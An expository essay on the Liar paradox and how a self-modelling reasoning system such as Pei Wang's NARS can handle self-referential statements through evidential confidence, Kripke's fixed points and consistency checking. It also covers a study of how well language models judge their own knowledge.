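# Self-reference and the Liar paradox in AI systems that model themselves: the case for zero confidence

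## The Liar sentence, evidence and confidence

The Liar paradox is a family of arguments that start from a sentence about its own truth and end in a contradiction. The standard example is "this sentence is false". The Megarian philosophers discussed the paradox, Aristotle and Cicero mentioned it, tradition credits a version to Epimenides of Crete, and medieval logicians such as Buridan wrote about it at length. In modern times it has shaped mathematical logic, since any formal theory of truth must either avoid the contradiction or accept it.

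The Liar sentence also matters for the design of reasoning systems, because a system that can represent its own beliefs can form such a sentence and needs rules for handling it. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, assigns it a confidence of 0 in his own system, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), because nothing in the system's experience bears on it. NARS uses "confidence" in a technical sense that differs from the everyday one, and most of the plausibility of Wang's answer depends on that definition.

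### Two forms of the paradox

Let F be the sentence "F is false". If F is true, then "F is false" is true, so F is false. If F is false, then "F is false" is true, and that sentence is F, so F is true. F is therefore true if and only if it is false, and if every sentence is true or false, F is both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011, last revised in July 2026) explains why the obvious way out, saying that F is neither true nor false, does not settle the matter. Let U be the sentence "U is not true". If U is neither true nor false, then it is not true. But that is what U states, so U is true after all. Bas van Fraassen named this version the "strengthened Liar" in 1968, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Liar Paradox*, writers have more often used his term for a different, related paradox.

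Very little goes into the derivation. Write T(A) for "A is true". Two rules govern T: from A, infer T(A) (the encyclopedia calls this *capture*), and from T(A), infer A (*release*). By construction U is equivalent to not-T(U). Then:

1. Either T(U) or not-T(U), by the law of excluded middle.
2. Suppose T(U). Release gives U, and U is equivalent to not-T(U). So T(U) and not-T(U).
3. Suppose not-T(U). That is equivalent to U, and capture gives T(U). So again T(U) and not-T(U).
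4. Either way there is a contradiction.

Dropping excluded middle does not help by itself. The supposition T(U) leads to not-T(U), so not-T(U) follows by reductio without any premises, and step 3 then runs as before. Classical logic allows one more step, usually called explosion, in which any sentence follows from a contradiction. A machine that reasoned classically with these rules for truth could therefore prove any sentence, including 1 = 0.

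### Wang's claim

Wang discusses the Liar in one paragraph of *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book still under development (section 5.2, *Self-awareness and self-control*). Wang says that some self-reference is inevitable once a system can think and talk about its own thinking. Self-awareness and self-control often need self-reference, he adds, and only certain forms of it produce nothing useful. In NARS, paradoxical statements such as the Liar will all get confidence 0, because "they cannot get any evidential support from the system's experience". Wang infers that they contribute little to the system's behaviour.

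He adds that their presence will cause little trouble, as long as the system does not spend too much time on them. Zero confidence does not guarantee this, because NARS allocates processing time by *priority*, a number separate from confidence. A statement with no evidence could in principle still use up a good deal of time.

The page has no date. The preface to *A General Theory of Intelligence* mentions Wang's 2006 monograph as the current form of his technical work, and his *Curriculum Vitae* dates his next monograph, *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, to 2013, so the preface was probably written between those years. Section 5.2 could be later. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) returns to self-awareness and self-control in a full-length article but does not mention the Liar. In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Wang directs readers to the second edition of *Non-Axiomatic Logic*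 (2025) for the formal system, and describes that edition as up to date. Section 5.2 does not derive the zero from the rules of the logic, so a reader has to work it out from Wang's definitions of truth and evidence.

### Truth as evidential support

Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources, and he designed NARS to work under these limits. The system has a fixed processing capacity, must respond in real time, and must accept any content that its formal language, Narsese, can express. The designer therefore cannot assume that new input will agree with old input, or keep out problematic sentences by banning their subject matter.

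According to Wang, these conditions rule out model-theoretic semantics, the usual account of truth in formal logic. On that account, a sentence is true if it matches a fact in a model, which is a complete and consistent description of the relevant part of the world. Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, objects that such a model fixes truth values for an outside observer but is of no use to the system, which has access only to its own history of inputs. Under what Wang calls *experience-grounded semantics*, a truth value in NARS therefore measures how far the system's experience supports a statement, not whether the statement matches a fact. The course notes *Measurements of Uncertainty* make a corresponding distinction between proof, which settles a truth value, and evidence, which shifts it without settling it.

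Conflicting judgments about the same statement are ordinary in NARS, which responds by pooling their evidence or choosing between them. Its typical inference rules take two premises that share a term and draw a conclusion about the other two terms, so a conflict over one statement does not let these rules derive an arbitrary conclusion about something else. NARS therefore does not need zero confidence to avoid explosion. Zero confidence has the narrower purpose of keeping a paradoxical statement from influencing later reasoning.

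### Counting evidence

The basic Narsese statement has the form S → P, roughly "S is a kind of P". Each term has an *extension*, the set of its known special cases, and an *intension*, the set of its known generalisations. Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, counts evidence for S → P by comparing these sets:

$$w^+ = |S^E \cap P^E| + |P^I \cap S^I|$$

$$w^- = |S^E - P^E| + |P^I - S^I|$$

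$$w = w^+ + w^-$$

Here E marks an extension and I an intension. The amounts of positive, negative and total evidence are $w^+$, $w^-$ and $w$. For "ravens are black", a black raven is positive evidence, a white raven is negative evidence, and a green shirt is neither.

Two ratios make up the truth value. *Frequency* is the positive share of the evidence and *confidence* compares the evidence so far with what the total will be after a little more has arrived:

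$$f = \frac{w^+}{w} \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}$$

The constant k sets how much future evidence goes into the comparison. Wang calls it a "personality parameter" because different systems may use different values. At the usual value of 1, no evidence gives a confidence of 0, one unit gives 0.5, and nine units give 0.9. No finite amount of evidence gives a confidence of 1.

Wang's example is "raven → black-thing ⟨9/10, 10/11⟩". The system treats the statement as if it had tested it ten times under ideal conditions and confirmed it nine times. It may not have run any such tests, because the value could also have come from inference or from a user.

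Confidence thus measures the amount of evidence, not the probability that the statement is true. *Measurements of Uncertainty* warns that a high confidence value does not mean the frequency is closer to the true probability. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, interprets confidence as relative stability, because the more evidence there already is, the less a new observation can change the frequency.

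How far it can move is easy to work out. Suppose k further units of evidence arrive. If all of them are negative, the frequency drops to $w^+/(w+k)$, and if all are positive it rises to $(w^+ + k)/(w+k)$. The near-future frequency must lie between these bounds, and the distance between them is exactly 1 − c. The midpoint of the interval is the *expectation*, the single number that NARS uses when it has to decide:

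$$e = c\,(f - 0.5) + 0.5$$

Low confidence pulls e toward 0.5 whatever the frequency.

### Revision

When the system has two judgments about one statement, and they rest on separate bodies of evidence, the revision rule pools them. Since w = kc/(1 − c), the amounts can be recovered from the confidences and added. With k = 1 this gives

$$f = \frac{f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2}{w_1 + w_2} \qquad c = \frac{w_1 + w_2}{w_1 + w_2 + 1}$$

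where $w_i = c_i/(1-c_i)$. Take a judgment ⟨1, 0.9⟩, which is nine positive units, and a judgment ⟨0, 0.5⟩, which is one negative unit. Together they make nine positive units out of ten, so the result is ⟨0.9, 10/11⟩, the raven value again. The confidence has gone up slightly, from 0.9 to about 0.91, even though the newcomer disagreed.

Confidence also rises when two judgments directly conflict. Pooling ⟨1, 0.9⟩ with ⟨0, 0.9⟩ gives nine positive units of evidence out of eighteen, which is a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of about 0.95. Disagreement therefore never lowers confidence under this rule. The rule requires separate bodies of evidence. If they overlap, the system picks one judgment instead of merging the two, so that it does not count the same input twice.

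Pooling a judgment with zero evidence changes nothing, because it adds 0 to both sums.

### Four states that are easy to confuse

In NARS, a false statement is very different from one with zero confidence, even though "I have zero confidence in that" usually means "I think it is false" in ordinary speech. Both also differ from a statement with mixed or thin support. The table gives one case of each, with k = 1.

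| State | Positive / total evidence | f | c | Range of near-future frequency | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0 / 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Evenly balanced | 9 / 18 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Weakly supported | 1 / 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 |
| No evidence | 0 / 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

A false statement is one that the system has a lot of evidence against and none for, so a planner can rely on its being false. If the system has no evidence about a statement, the planner has nothing to rely on, because the frequency would be 0 divided by 0 and the next observation could move it to either end of the scale.

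A decision rule that used only the expectation e could not distinguish evenly balanced evidence from no evidence, because e is 0.5 in both cases. However, one new positive unit of evidence raises e to only 0.525 for the balanced statement, compared with 0.75 for the statement that had no evidence.

The distinction matters for a Liar sentence because Wang's zero confidence requires that neither half of the derivation count as evidence. One half goes from the sentence's truth to its falsity, and the other goes from its falsity to its truth. If the two halves counted as separate evidence, one against the sentence and one for it, the sentence would have a frequency of 0.5. By the revision rule, each further pass through the argument that counted as new evidence would then make the system *more* confident in that value.

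### Zero as a limit

Wang writes that NARS will give these statements a confidence of 0, but his own semantics does not allow any judgment to have that value. In the 2004 paper, every judgment in the system rests on a positive, finite amount of evidence, so its confidence lies strictly between 0 and 1. The paper uses null evidence only as a limiting case that helps to interpret the numbers. *Measurements of Uncertainty* and a companion set of notes, *Evidence and Uncertainty*, both confine null evidence to the meta-language, which the designer uses to describe the system from outside.

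The most charitable reading is probably that the system stores no judgment about the Liar sentence. In Narsese, a statement can appear without a truth value, either as a question or as part of a larger statement, as in "John knows that soccer balls are round". "Confidence 0" would then be an observer's description of a missing judgment. Wang may instead mean a confidence too low to make a practical difference. Wang and colleagues describe a mental operation (an action the system takes on its own reasoning) that lets the system doubt a belief by somewhat reducing the system's confidence in it. Section 5.2 does not specify which reading is correct.

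The counting formulas do not produce the zero either. Wang defines "→" as reflexive, so every term the system has met belongs to its own extension and its own intension. S is therefore in the extension of S, P is in the intension of P, and the total evidence for S → P is at least two once the system has met both terms. Taken literally, the formulas give w = 0 only when the system has met neither term, which is hardly the case for "this sentence" and "false". Wang's claim can survive this, because the formulas describe an idealised experience, while a running system gets its truth values from input or inference. The claim must then be that neither source ever supplies evidence for a Liar sentence. Input is the less secure source, because the OpenNARS implementation gives a judgment entered without a truth value the default ⟨1, 0.9⟩. A user who typed in a Liar sentence and left the value blank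 would therefore give it nine units of positive evidence.

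## How statements about itself enter a reasoning system

A Liar sentence can enter the system even if no user types it in. NARS produces statements about its own reasoning in ordinary operation, and Narsese lets any statement become part of another. Designers mostly want these features so that the system can have beliefs about itself and about its other beliefs. A Liar sentence requires something narrower, a sentence about itself, but a language that can express beliefs about beliefs can usually express Liar sentences too.

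### Inner sensing and the SELF term

An operation in NARS is anything the system can carry out directly, from moving a robot's arm to giving a concept more attention. Wang and colleagues represent the operation of opening a door as a statement about the system:

$$(\{\mathit{SELF}\} \times \{\mathit{door\_1}\}) \to \mathit{open}$$

The cross joins terms into an ordered list, and SELF is a reserved term for the system as a whole. "John opened the door" has the same form, with John in place of SELF. In the 2010 specification, Wang had represented an operation by its arguments alone, with no term for the agent.

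At first, SELF means only the system's built-in operations. Wang and colleagues write, "*I* am whatever I can do and feel". The meaning then grows as the system learns when its operations work, what they lead to and how other agents relate to it. Nothing guarantees that this self-image will converge on a "true self".

NARS has mental operations for doubting a belief, turning a judgment ("it is cold") into a goal ("close the window"), and directing attention to a concept without new input about it. These operations can produce sensations. In every inference cycle, the system also senses which concept it has just selected and which task it derived from which. These sensations enter the input stream as Narsese sentences, and the system reasons about them much as it does about reports from outside. It can later use them to answer questions such as "Where does that conclusion come from?"

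Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about cats. Suppose the system is working on the question "cat → animal?" and the question's priority passes a threshold. The system then experiences an event of wondering:

$$(\{\mathit{SELF}\} \times (\mathit{cat} \to \mathit{animal})) \to \mathit{wonder}$$

In the demonstration, the system receives this sentence as input, followed by the question "What am I?" It answers by rewriting the relation so that SELF becomes the subject, and outputs "I am somebody who wonders whether cats are animals", with a truth value of ⟨1, 0.9⟩.

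That truth value applies to the statement that the system is wondering. The statement "cat → animal" is only a part of that larger statement and has no truth value of its own, and the system may have no evidence about it. The same would hold for a question about a Liar sentence. The system could have a well-supported belief that it wonders about the sentence, but this belief would not support the sentence itself. Wang's claim that experience offers no evidence for a Liar sentence is therefore compatible with the system having a great deal of experience *of* the sentence.

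This self-knowledge stays partial for several reasons. The code that selects concepts and beliefs is written in a programming language, and the system cannot access it through Narsese. Only the traces and reports of mental operations reach the input buffers, which have a fixed size, and the system does not have time to work out all the implications of what they contain. It can revise the beliefs it forms from this input like any others. In another demonstration, the system learns that it is a robot and that it picks up trash, each with the default confidence of 0.9. It combines the two into "a robot who picks up trash" with a confidence of 0.81, the product of the two values. Wang and colleagues contrast this with John McCarthy's "logical AI", which assumes that a system simply has certain facts about its own mental states.

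Wang notes in the 2010 specification that the results of sensors that monitor the reasoning process "can be self-referential", but does not work out a case. For example, if a sensor produces the report "the belief now under consideration is poorly supported", the report becomes a statement about itself when the system considers it.

### Statements inside statements

The cat example depends on the fifth of Narsese's eight layers, where Wang lets a statement in parentheses serve as a term. The resulting *higher-order statements* let the system represent what somebody knows, believes or denies. According to *Statement as Term*, a page of Wang's course notes at Temple University, there is no need to separate second-order statements from third-order ones or to limit the order, so "John believes that Mary doubts that cats are animals" is as legitimate as "cats are animals".

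Although statements can be nested without limit, a statement cannot contain itself. In the specification, a single word has a syntactic complexity of 1, and a compound term has a complexity of 1 plus the sum of its components' complexities. A statement that was one of its own components would need a complexity n that is at least n + 1, which is impossible for any finite number. Wang does not state a ban on self-containment, but it follows from this definition.

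A Liar sentence in Narsese therefore needs a name. Names are available, because the course notes allow a term to name a statement, and the specification suggests the equivalence copula ⇔ ("if and only if") for giving a complex operation a simple name. Applied to statements, the same device yields

$$L \Leftrightarrow (\{L\} \to [\mathit{false}])$$

or "L holds if and only if L is false". Every part of this is grammatical. The name of a constant term is unique within a system, so both occurrences of L lead to the same concept. A variable could not do this job by itself, because its name has meaning only inside one sentence.

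The word "false" in this formula is an ordinary learnt term. In Wang's notes, the system learns most attributes of statements, such as "necessary" and "possible", rather than having them built into the logic, and it would presumably learn "false" in the same way. Negation is built in, but using it to write a shorter Liar sentence, L ⇔ ¬L, produces a statement that is simply false. A theorem in the specification makes S₁ ⇔ ¬S₂ equivalent to the negation of S₁ ⇔ S₂, so L ⇔ ¬L is the negation of L ⇔ L, which is true of every statement in the idealised logic on which NARS is based. The version with a learnt "false" avoids this result unless the system has also learnt that calling a statement false is equivalent to negating it.

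### Testimony and description

A user can enter either formula as a judgment, which gets the default confidence if the user states no value. They can also enter the formula as a question or embed it in a report, such as "Epimenides said that L". The report may be very well supported, since the system can have good evidence about who said what.

Screening each input separately would not be enough, because a paradox can be spread over several inputs that are harmless on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the example of a postcard: the front reads "the sentence on the back side is true", and the back reads "the sentence on the front side is false". Neither sentence refers to itself, and either would be unobjectionable on a different postcard. A user could enter the two sentences days apart.

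A sentence can also refer to itself by a description that happens to fit it. NARS records when each sentence arrived or was derived, and Wang expects most systems to have some sensors that report properties of particular data items. With a sensor for creation times, the system could form beliefs about "the belief I formed at step 412". Suppose it forms the belief "the belief I formed at step 412 is false". If it forms this belief at step 500, it is making an ordinary correction of an old mistake, but if this is the only belief it forms at step 412, the sentence is a Liar sentence.

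Generalisations raise the same difficulty in a more realistic form. A system that discovers a faulty sensor might conclude "every belief I formed in the last hundred steps is false". This conclusion is one of those beliefs, so it cannot be true. If at least one other belief from the period is true, the conclusion is false and there is no paradox. If all the others are false, the conclusion cannot be false either, because then some belief from the period would have to be true, and none is. To find out which case it is in, the system would have to check its other beliefs from that period, which may be about anything.

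### Self-reference without "this"

Removing demonstratives, names and clock times from the language would still not remove Liar sentences. The reason is the *diagonal lemma*, which applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic. Kurt Gödel showed how to give every formula a code number, so that statements about numbers can double as statements about formulas. Let φ(x) be any property that a theory S can express, and let ⟨ψ⟩ be the code number of the sentence ψ. The lemma states that for every φ there is a sentence ψ such that

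$$S \vdash \psi \leftrightarrow \varphi\langle\psi\rangle$$

In words, S proves that ψ holds if and only if ψ has the property φ.

Let d(n) be the code of the sentence that results from taking formula number n and putting the number n in place of its variable. Arithmetic can describe this operation because it is a mechanical manipulation of symbols. Now take the formula "d(x) has property φ" and call its code m. Putting m in place of x gives the sentence ψ, "d(m) has property φ". Since ψ is formula number m with m in place of its variable, d(m) is the code of ψ. So ψ attributes φ to its own code, although it contains no word like "this" and no name introduced for itself.

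W. V. Quine devised an English sentence that works the same way: "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation" yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation. A reader who appends the quoted phrase to its own quotation gets the same sentence back.

If φ is "is not true", the lemma gives a sentence λ that is equivalent to ¬T⟨λ⟩. Capture and release make λ equivalent to T⟨λ⟩ as well, so the theory is inconsistent. Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth makes this argument precise. No consistent theory that includes arithmetic can contain capture and release for all its own sentences.

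NARS is not a theory of this kind because it has no axioms and never proves anything with certainty, so the lemma does not apply to it directly. According to Temple University's course notes, however, NARS can emulate any logic by treating that logic's propositions and truth values as terms and its rules as implication statements. A NARS system that had learnt arithmetic in this way could construct λ inside the emulation. If the emulated theory were inconsistent, the inconsistency would be a property of that theory, and the system would not have to apply explosion to its own beliefs.

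### What self-reference is for, and the price of a ban

Much of a reasoning system's ordinary competence depends on statements about itself, which is a reason not to forbid them. Monitoring needs statements about what the system is doing and how well, error correction needs statements about which beliefs led to a bad result, and planning needs statements that connect the system's possible actions with outcomes. Wang and colleagues demonstrate the use in planning with a story about Michael, who sells a car and then gets rich. From this, NARS derives, with a confidence of 0.31, that anyone who sells a car gets rich. Given the goal of becoming rich, it substitutes SELF for "anyone" and derives the goal of selling a car. The advice is poor, but the system can correct it by observing people who sell cars and stay poor.

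None of these examples requires a sentence about itself, so a selective ban looks attractive. The best-known ban of this kind is Tarski's hierarchy of languages. The bottom language, L₀, has no truth predicate. The next, L₁, has a predicate for the truth of L₀ sentences, L₂ has one for the truth of sentences in L₀ and L₁, and so on. A sentence can attribute truth or falsity only to sentences in lower languages, so no sentence can attribute falsity to itself.

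The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most writers today consider the hierarchy too drastic, and it explains why with an example from Saul Kripke. Nixon says, "All of Jones' utterances about Watergate are true." Jones says, "Most of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false." Each sentence would have to be above the other, so the hierarchy cannot contain both. Yet they nearly always have ordinary truth values. A paradox arises only if everything else Jones said about Watergate is true and exactly half of Nixon's other utterances about it are false. Nixon's sentence is then true if and only if Jones's is. But Nixon's sentence also breaks the tie among his utterances, so Jones's is true if and only if Nixon's is false.

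Two AI systems that kept records of each other's reliability would be in the position of Nixon and Jones. To exclude a rare coincidence, a hierarchy would prevent them from making general assessments of each other. It would also split a rule such as "any belief of mine may turn out to be wrong" into a separate rule for each level. Wang declines to impose such levels. Experience cannot alter the grammar, inference rules or basic control routines of NARS, but this limits what the system can change about itself, not which statements it can form.

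Another way to restrict the language is to treat knowledge and belief as *modal operators*. An operator attaches to a sentence directly, as "not" does, whereas a predicate applies to a sentence's name. Standard propositional modal logic has no counterpart of the diagonal lemma, so the paradoxes cannot arise in it. But this logic also cannot express "something Mary told me is false", which refers to a sentence without giving its content. Many researchers accepted this limitation after Richard Montague proved in 1963 that a knowledge predicate leads to inconsistency under four modest principles. Richmond Thomason later extended the result to belief.

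The computer scientist Donald Perlis argued against that retreat in two papers titled *Languages with Self-Reference* (1985 and 1988). He held that an intelligent system must be able to name its own sentences and generalise about them. The earlier paper keeps classical logic and unrestricted naming but weakens the truth schema. For a Liar sentence λ, the weakened schema implies only that λ is true if and only if its negation is true. This is odd but consistent, since the theory can hold that neither is true. In the later paper, Perlis showed that modal logics run into the same inconsistencies once they get comparable powers of self-reference, so they had avoided them by being less expressive.

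Thomas Bolander's doctoral thesis, *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (2003), deals with the same design problem for an agent whose beliefs are sentences of a first-order theory. Bolander uses graphs to represent how each sentence's truth depends on other sentences, and from these graphs he proves that several theories of introspection are consistent.

Perlis and Bolander both have to ensure consistency in advance, because their systems use classical logic, in which a single contradiction entails every statement. Contradictions don't have this effect in NARS, so Wang can leave its language, Narsese, unrestricted. But he relies much more heavily on the claim that evidence for the paradoxical sentences will never appear.

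### How accurately language models judge their own knowledge

NARS stores a confidence value with each belief, and a suitable mental operation could report that value. Language models have no such record. They compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), but they do not receive those probabilities as input, so any information they have about their own uncertainty must come from another internal signal.

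*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim research report, describes two experiments on whether models can use such a signal. The researchers avoided asking the models about themselves because a model trained on human text can easily produce a convincing self-description, whether or not it is accurate. The models tested included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. Newer models have since overtaken them, so the scores are best read as describing the 2025 generation.

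In the Delegate Game, each model first answered a full set of questions, which established what it could and could not get right. It could then answer each question or pass it to a teammate, to maximise the team's score. The prompt included a record of the teammate's earlier performance. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the questions it finds hard to the teammate and so improve on its original accuracy. Eight of the 11 models showed above-chance improvement on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions. Only two did so on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers.

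Part of the gap came from the format. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded once the researchers added answer options, and performance on the reasoning questions fell when they removed the options. Accuracy is also an imprecise measure, because a model may detect its uncertainty well and still delegate far too often, as Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did. The researchers therefore calculated how closely each model's choices to answer or delegate matched its original success on the same questions, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Most models scored significantly above 0 on every set of questions, but the highest score was 0.32. Even that score may overstate how well a model detects its own uncertainty, since it can partly guess a question's difficulty from surface features such as length. After the researchers controlled for some of these features,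 the relation remained significant on all four sets for Grok-3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4, and a DeepSeek model.

The Second Chance Game tested whether a model can predict its own answers. The model was shown a question it had already answered, without its earlier answer, and was told that the answer had been wrong and that it should choose a different one. In the control condition, it was told that the answer had been lost in transmission. Several models changed their answers more often in the game than in the control condition, as expected if they could predict their earlier choices.

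Other explanations remain possible, though. The researchers could examine the answer probabilities of four models. When these models changed an answer, they switched to their original second choice between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the model and question set, so they were not just picking implausible options. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 also spread their probabilities more widely in the game than in the original test, which suggests they may have changed answers more often by choosing more randomly. The researchers conclude that the models had limited success, and that all but one may have been compensating for an inability to predict their own answers.

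These results suggest that a language model's judgment about its own knowledge is real but weak evidence, so a system that stored such judgments as beliefs would have reason to give them low confidence. The researchers could measure how weak the evidence was because they had an independent record of which questions each model got right, but no such record exists for a Liar sentence.

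## Telling paradoxical statements from other self-reference

A reasoning system can't check its answer to a Liar sentence against a known correct one, but it can often tell from the form of a set of statements whether they are paradoxical. It can do this by turning each statement into an equation about truth values and checking whether the equations have a solution. This test shows that many self-referential statements are not paradoxical, including some that look as tangled as the Liar.

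### Statements as equations

Here 1 means true, 0 means false, and a letter stands for the truth value of each statement. A statement is true exactly when things are as it describes, so its letter equals the value of its content. The Liar sentence "F is false" gives the equation F = 1 − F. "This sentence is true", which logicians call the *truth-teller*, gives t = t. "This sentence has five words" also refers to itself, but its truth depends on its word count and not on its own truth value, so counting the words gives v = 1.

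Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, writes a system of statements as x = F(x), where x lists the truth values and F computes each statement's content from them. A *consistent assignment* gives every statement a value of 0 or 1 so that all the equations hold. If no assignment is consistent, the system is inconsistent. If several are consistent and they disagree about a statement, that statement is underdetermined. Otherwise, the statement is true or false.

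The next step is to draw an arrow from one statement to another whenever the second mentions the truth of the first. A finite set of statements can be paradoxical only if the arrows form a cycle, because otherwise a reader can evaluate the statements in the order of the arrows and will always finish.

Statements that refer to each other in a cycle are not necessarily paradoxical. Suppose several statements form a circle, and each says only that the next one is true or that it is false. Going once round the circle flips the truth value once for each "false". An odd number of flips contradicts the starting value, so no assignment of truth values is consistent. An even number restores the starting value, so exactly two assignments are consistent. *Revisiting the Aerts-Broekaert-Smets quantum model of the liar paradox* (2026) works through the circles of two. If each sentence says the other is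 false, one can be true and the other false, in either order. If the first says the second is false and the second says the first is true, as on the two-sided postcard, the values keep flipping and never stabilise.

### Working outward from "unknown"

Saul Kripke's "Outline of a Theory of Truth" (1975) contains a procedure that settles many self-referential statements without guessing. Every statement starts as unknown (u). In each round, the reader evaluates all the statements using the previous round's values, and stops when a round changes nothing.

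This requires rules for calculating with unknown values. The usual choice is the *strong Kleene* scheme, after the logician Stephen Kleene. "Not" turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and leaves u as u. The tables for "and" and "or" are:

| and | 1 | u | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | u | 0 |
| **u** | u | u | 0 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

| or | 1 | u | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **u** | 1 | u | u |
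| **0** | 1 | u | 0 |

An "and" statement is false if either half is false, and an "or" statement is true if either half is true, even if the other half is unknown. Otherwise, an unknown part can leave the whole statement unknown.

Later rounds can add values but never withdraw them, so with n statements, at most n rounds can change anything before the process stops. The result is Kripke's *least fixed point*. It is "fixed" because another round would not change it, and "least" because it contains only the values that the procedure had to assign. Statements that have a value there are *grounded*, and the rest are *ungrounded*. Languages that can generalise over infinitely many sentences may need infinitely many rounds, but a working system has only finitely many beliefs.

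### Four cases

**The Liar.** In F = 1 − F, the right-hand side is u as long as F is u, so the procedure never starts. Trying the two values by hand gives 0 = 1 and 1 = 0. The Liar is ungrounded and has no consistent assignment. (It would have one if truth came in degrees, since F = 0.5 solves the equation.)

**The truth-teller.** In t = t, the value also stays unknown, but both 0 and 1 satisfy the equation. The sentence can be true or false without contradiction, and no fact decides which.

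"This sentence is false, and snow is green" begins with the same words as the Liar sentence, but it is false rather than paradoxical. Its equation is s = (1 − s) AND 0. In the first round, the left half is unknown and the right half is 0, so the whole is 0, which is the only consistent value for s.

**The circle with one solution.** Statement A calls B true, and B calls C false. C makes two claims at once: A is false, and B is true. Bae uses this example, and its equations are

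$$a = b \qquad b = 1 - c \qquad c = (1 - a)\ \text{and}\ b$$

Kripke's procedure assigns no truth values here, because A's value depends on B's, B's depends on C's, and C's depends on both A's and B's. Yet exactly one of the eight possible assignments is consistent. A and B must have the same value, so C, the claim that one is false and the other true, is false. B is therefore true, and so is A.

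The Kleene tables miss this solution because they treat each unknown separately. They assign unknown to "unknown and unknown" in C's equation and cannot take into account that a and b are the same unknown. Bae points out that repeated substitution has a similar limitation in ordinary algebra, where replacing x by 2x − 3 in x = 2x − 3 goes on forever, although x = 3 solves the equation.

Guessing all three values and re-evaluating them does not help much either. Starting with all three false gives (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and then (0, 1, 0) again. All seven wrong guesses end up in that loop, so this method gives the correct values, (1, 1, 0), only if they were the first guess.

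| Case | Equation | Settled by Kripke's procedure? | Consistent assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | F = 1 − F | No | 0 |
| Truth-teller | t = t | No | 2 |
| "This sentence is false, and snow is green" | s = (1 − s) and 0 | Yes, false | 1 |
| A, B, C circle | a = b, b = 1 − c, c = (1 − a) and b | No | 1 |

### Ungrounded is not the same as paradoxical

Every paradoxical system is ungrounded. The Kleene tables return a definite value only when every way of filling in the unknowns would give the same result, so any value the procedure reaches holds in every consistent assignment. If the procedure settles every statement in a system, the system is not paradoxical. Some ungrounded systems, such as the truth-teller and the circle, are not paradoxical either.

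If A, B and C may lack truth values, leaving all three without one is also stable, so someone could object that the circle's solution depends on assuming that every statement is true or false. Kripke's theory allows both assignments as fixed points. He calls a fixed point *intrinsic* if its values don't conflict with those of any other fixed point. The circle's solution qualifies, because the only alternative is to leave all three statements without values, and a missing value conflicts with nothing. Neither value of the truth-teller qualifies, because each conflicts with the other. So even a reader who accepts truth-value gaps has a reason to treat the circle differently from the truth-teller.

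Kripke's procedure takes little computation, so a designer might use it alone and give confidence 0 to every statement it leaves unknown. This rule would treat the Liar as Wang intends, but it would also discard the solution to the circle, which could be useful. If A, B and C were three monitoring programs reporting on one another, the solution would identify C as the one whose report is wrong.

Ordinary inference in NARS probably has the same weakness, since a conclusion gets its evidence from premises that already have evidence, and no statement in the circle has any. The system does have evidence about who said what, but to reach the answer it would have to use the three equivalences themselves as premises and reason about them together.

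A designer who adds the counting step also has to decide which statements to count over. A belief set containing even one Liar sentence has no consistent assignment of truth values, so a system that counted over all its beliefs would conclude that everything was inconsistent. Running Kripke's procedure first avoids much of this problem. It settles "the Liar sentence is true, or snow is white" as true, even though the first half is paradoxical. The system then needs to count only over the unsettled statements that depend on one another. It may have to repeat the count when its other beliefs change, because some statements, like those of Nixon and Jones about Watergate, are paradoxical only if certain facts hold.

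### What counting costs

With n statements there are 2ⁿ assignments to try, which is 8 for the circle, about a million for 20 statements and over a billion for 30. A system can usually try fewer by guessing only enough values to break every cycle. In the circle, it only has to guess B, which takes two trials instead of eight. A has the same value as B, C is false whichever value is guessed, and B must therefore be true.

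However, no known method can quickly determine whether any given set of statements is paradoxical. To see why, suppose each variable in a logical formula φ is a truth-teller, which is free to take either value, and we add the sentence "φ holds, or this sentence is false" (a version of Curry's sentence). The new sentence can be true if some choice of values makes φ true, but if none does, φ is always false and the sentence reduces to the Liar. A fast test for paradox would therefore also be a fast test for whether any formula can be true. This is the Boolean satisfiability problem, for which no known method is fast on every input, though solvers such as Z3, which Bae used to check his materials, can solve many large practical instances.

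NARS must respond in real time, so it would sometimes have to act before such a search had finished. Zero confidence is a reasonable starting point for a statement that is still being checked. It has no effect when the system pools evidence, so a later answer would replace it. The risk is in treating zero confidence as final and ending the search.

### Rewriting the Liar as a conflict

Counting shows that a system has no solution but doesn't locate the contradiction. In *From Liar Paradox to Incongruent Sets*, Singh and Parmar (2025) propose making the contradiction explicit by replacing a Liar-type sentence with a finite set of sentences that do not refer to themselves. Each sentence can be true, but they cannot all be true together. Singh and Parmar call such a set *incongruent*. The simplest example is the pair p and not-p, where p is a new symbol that stands for the truth of the original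 sentence.

The method replaces each self-reference with a new symbol, adds a sentence stating the condition that the self-reference stood for, and repeats until no self-reference is left. Every resulting sentence has ordinary classical truth conditions. The method covers only cases where this process ends, so it excludes Yablo's paradox, in which each sentence in an infinite sequence says that all later ones are untrue.

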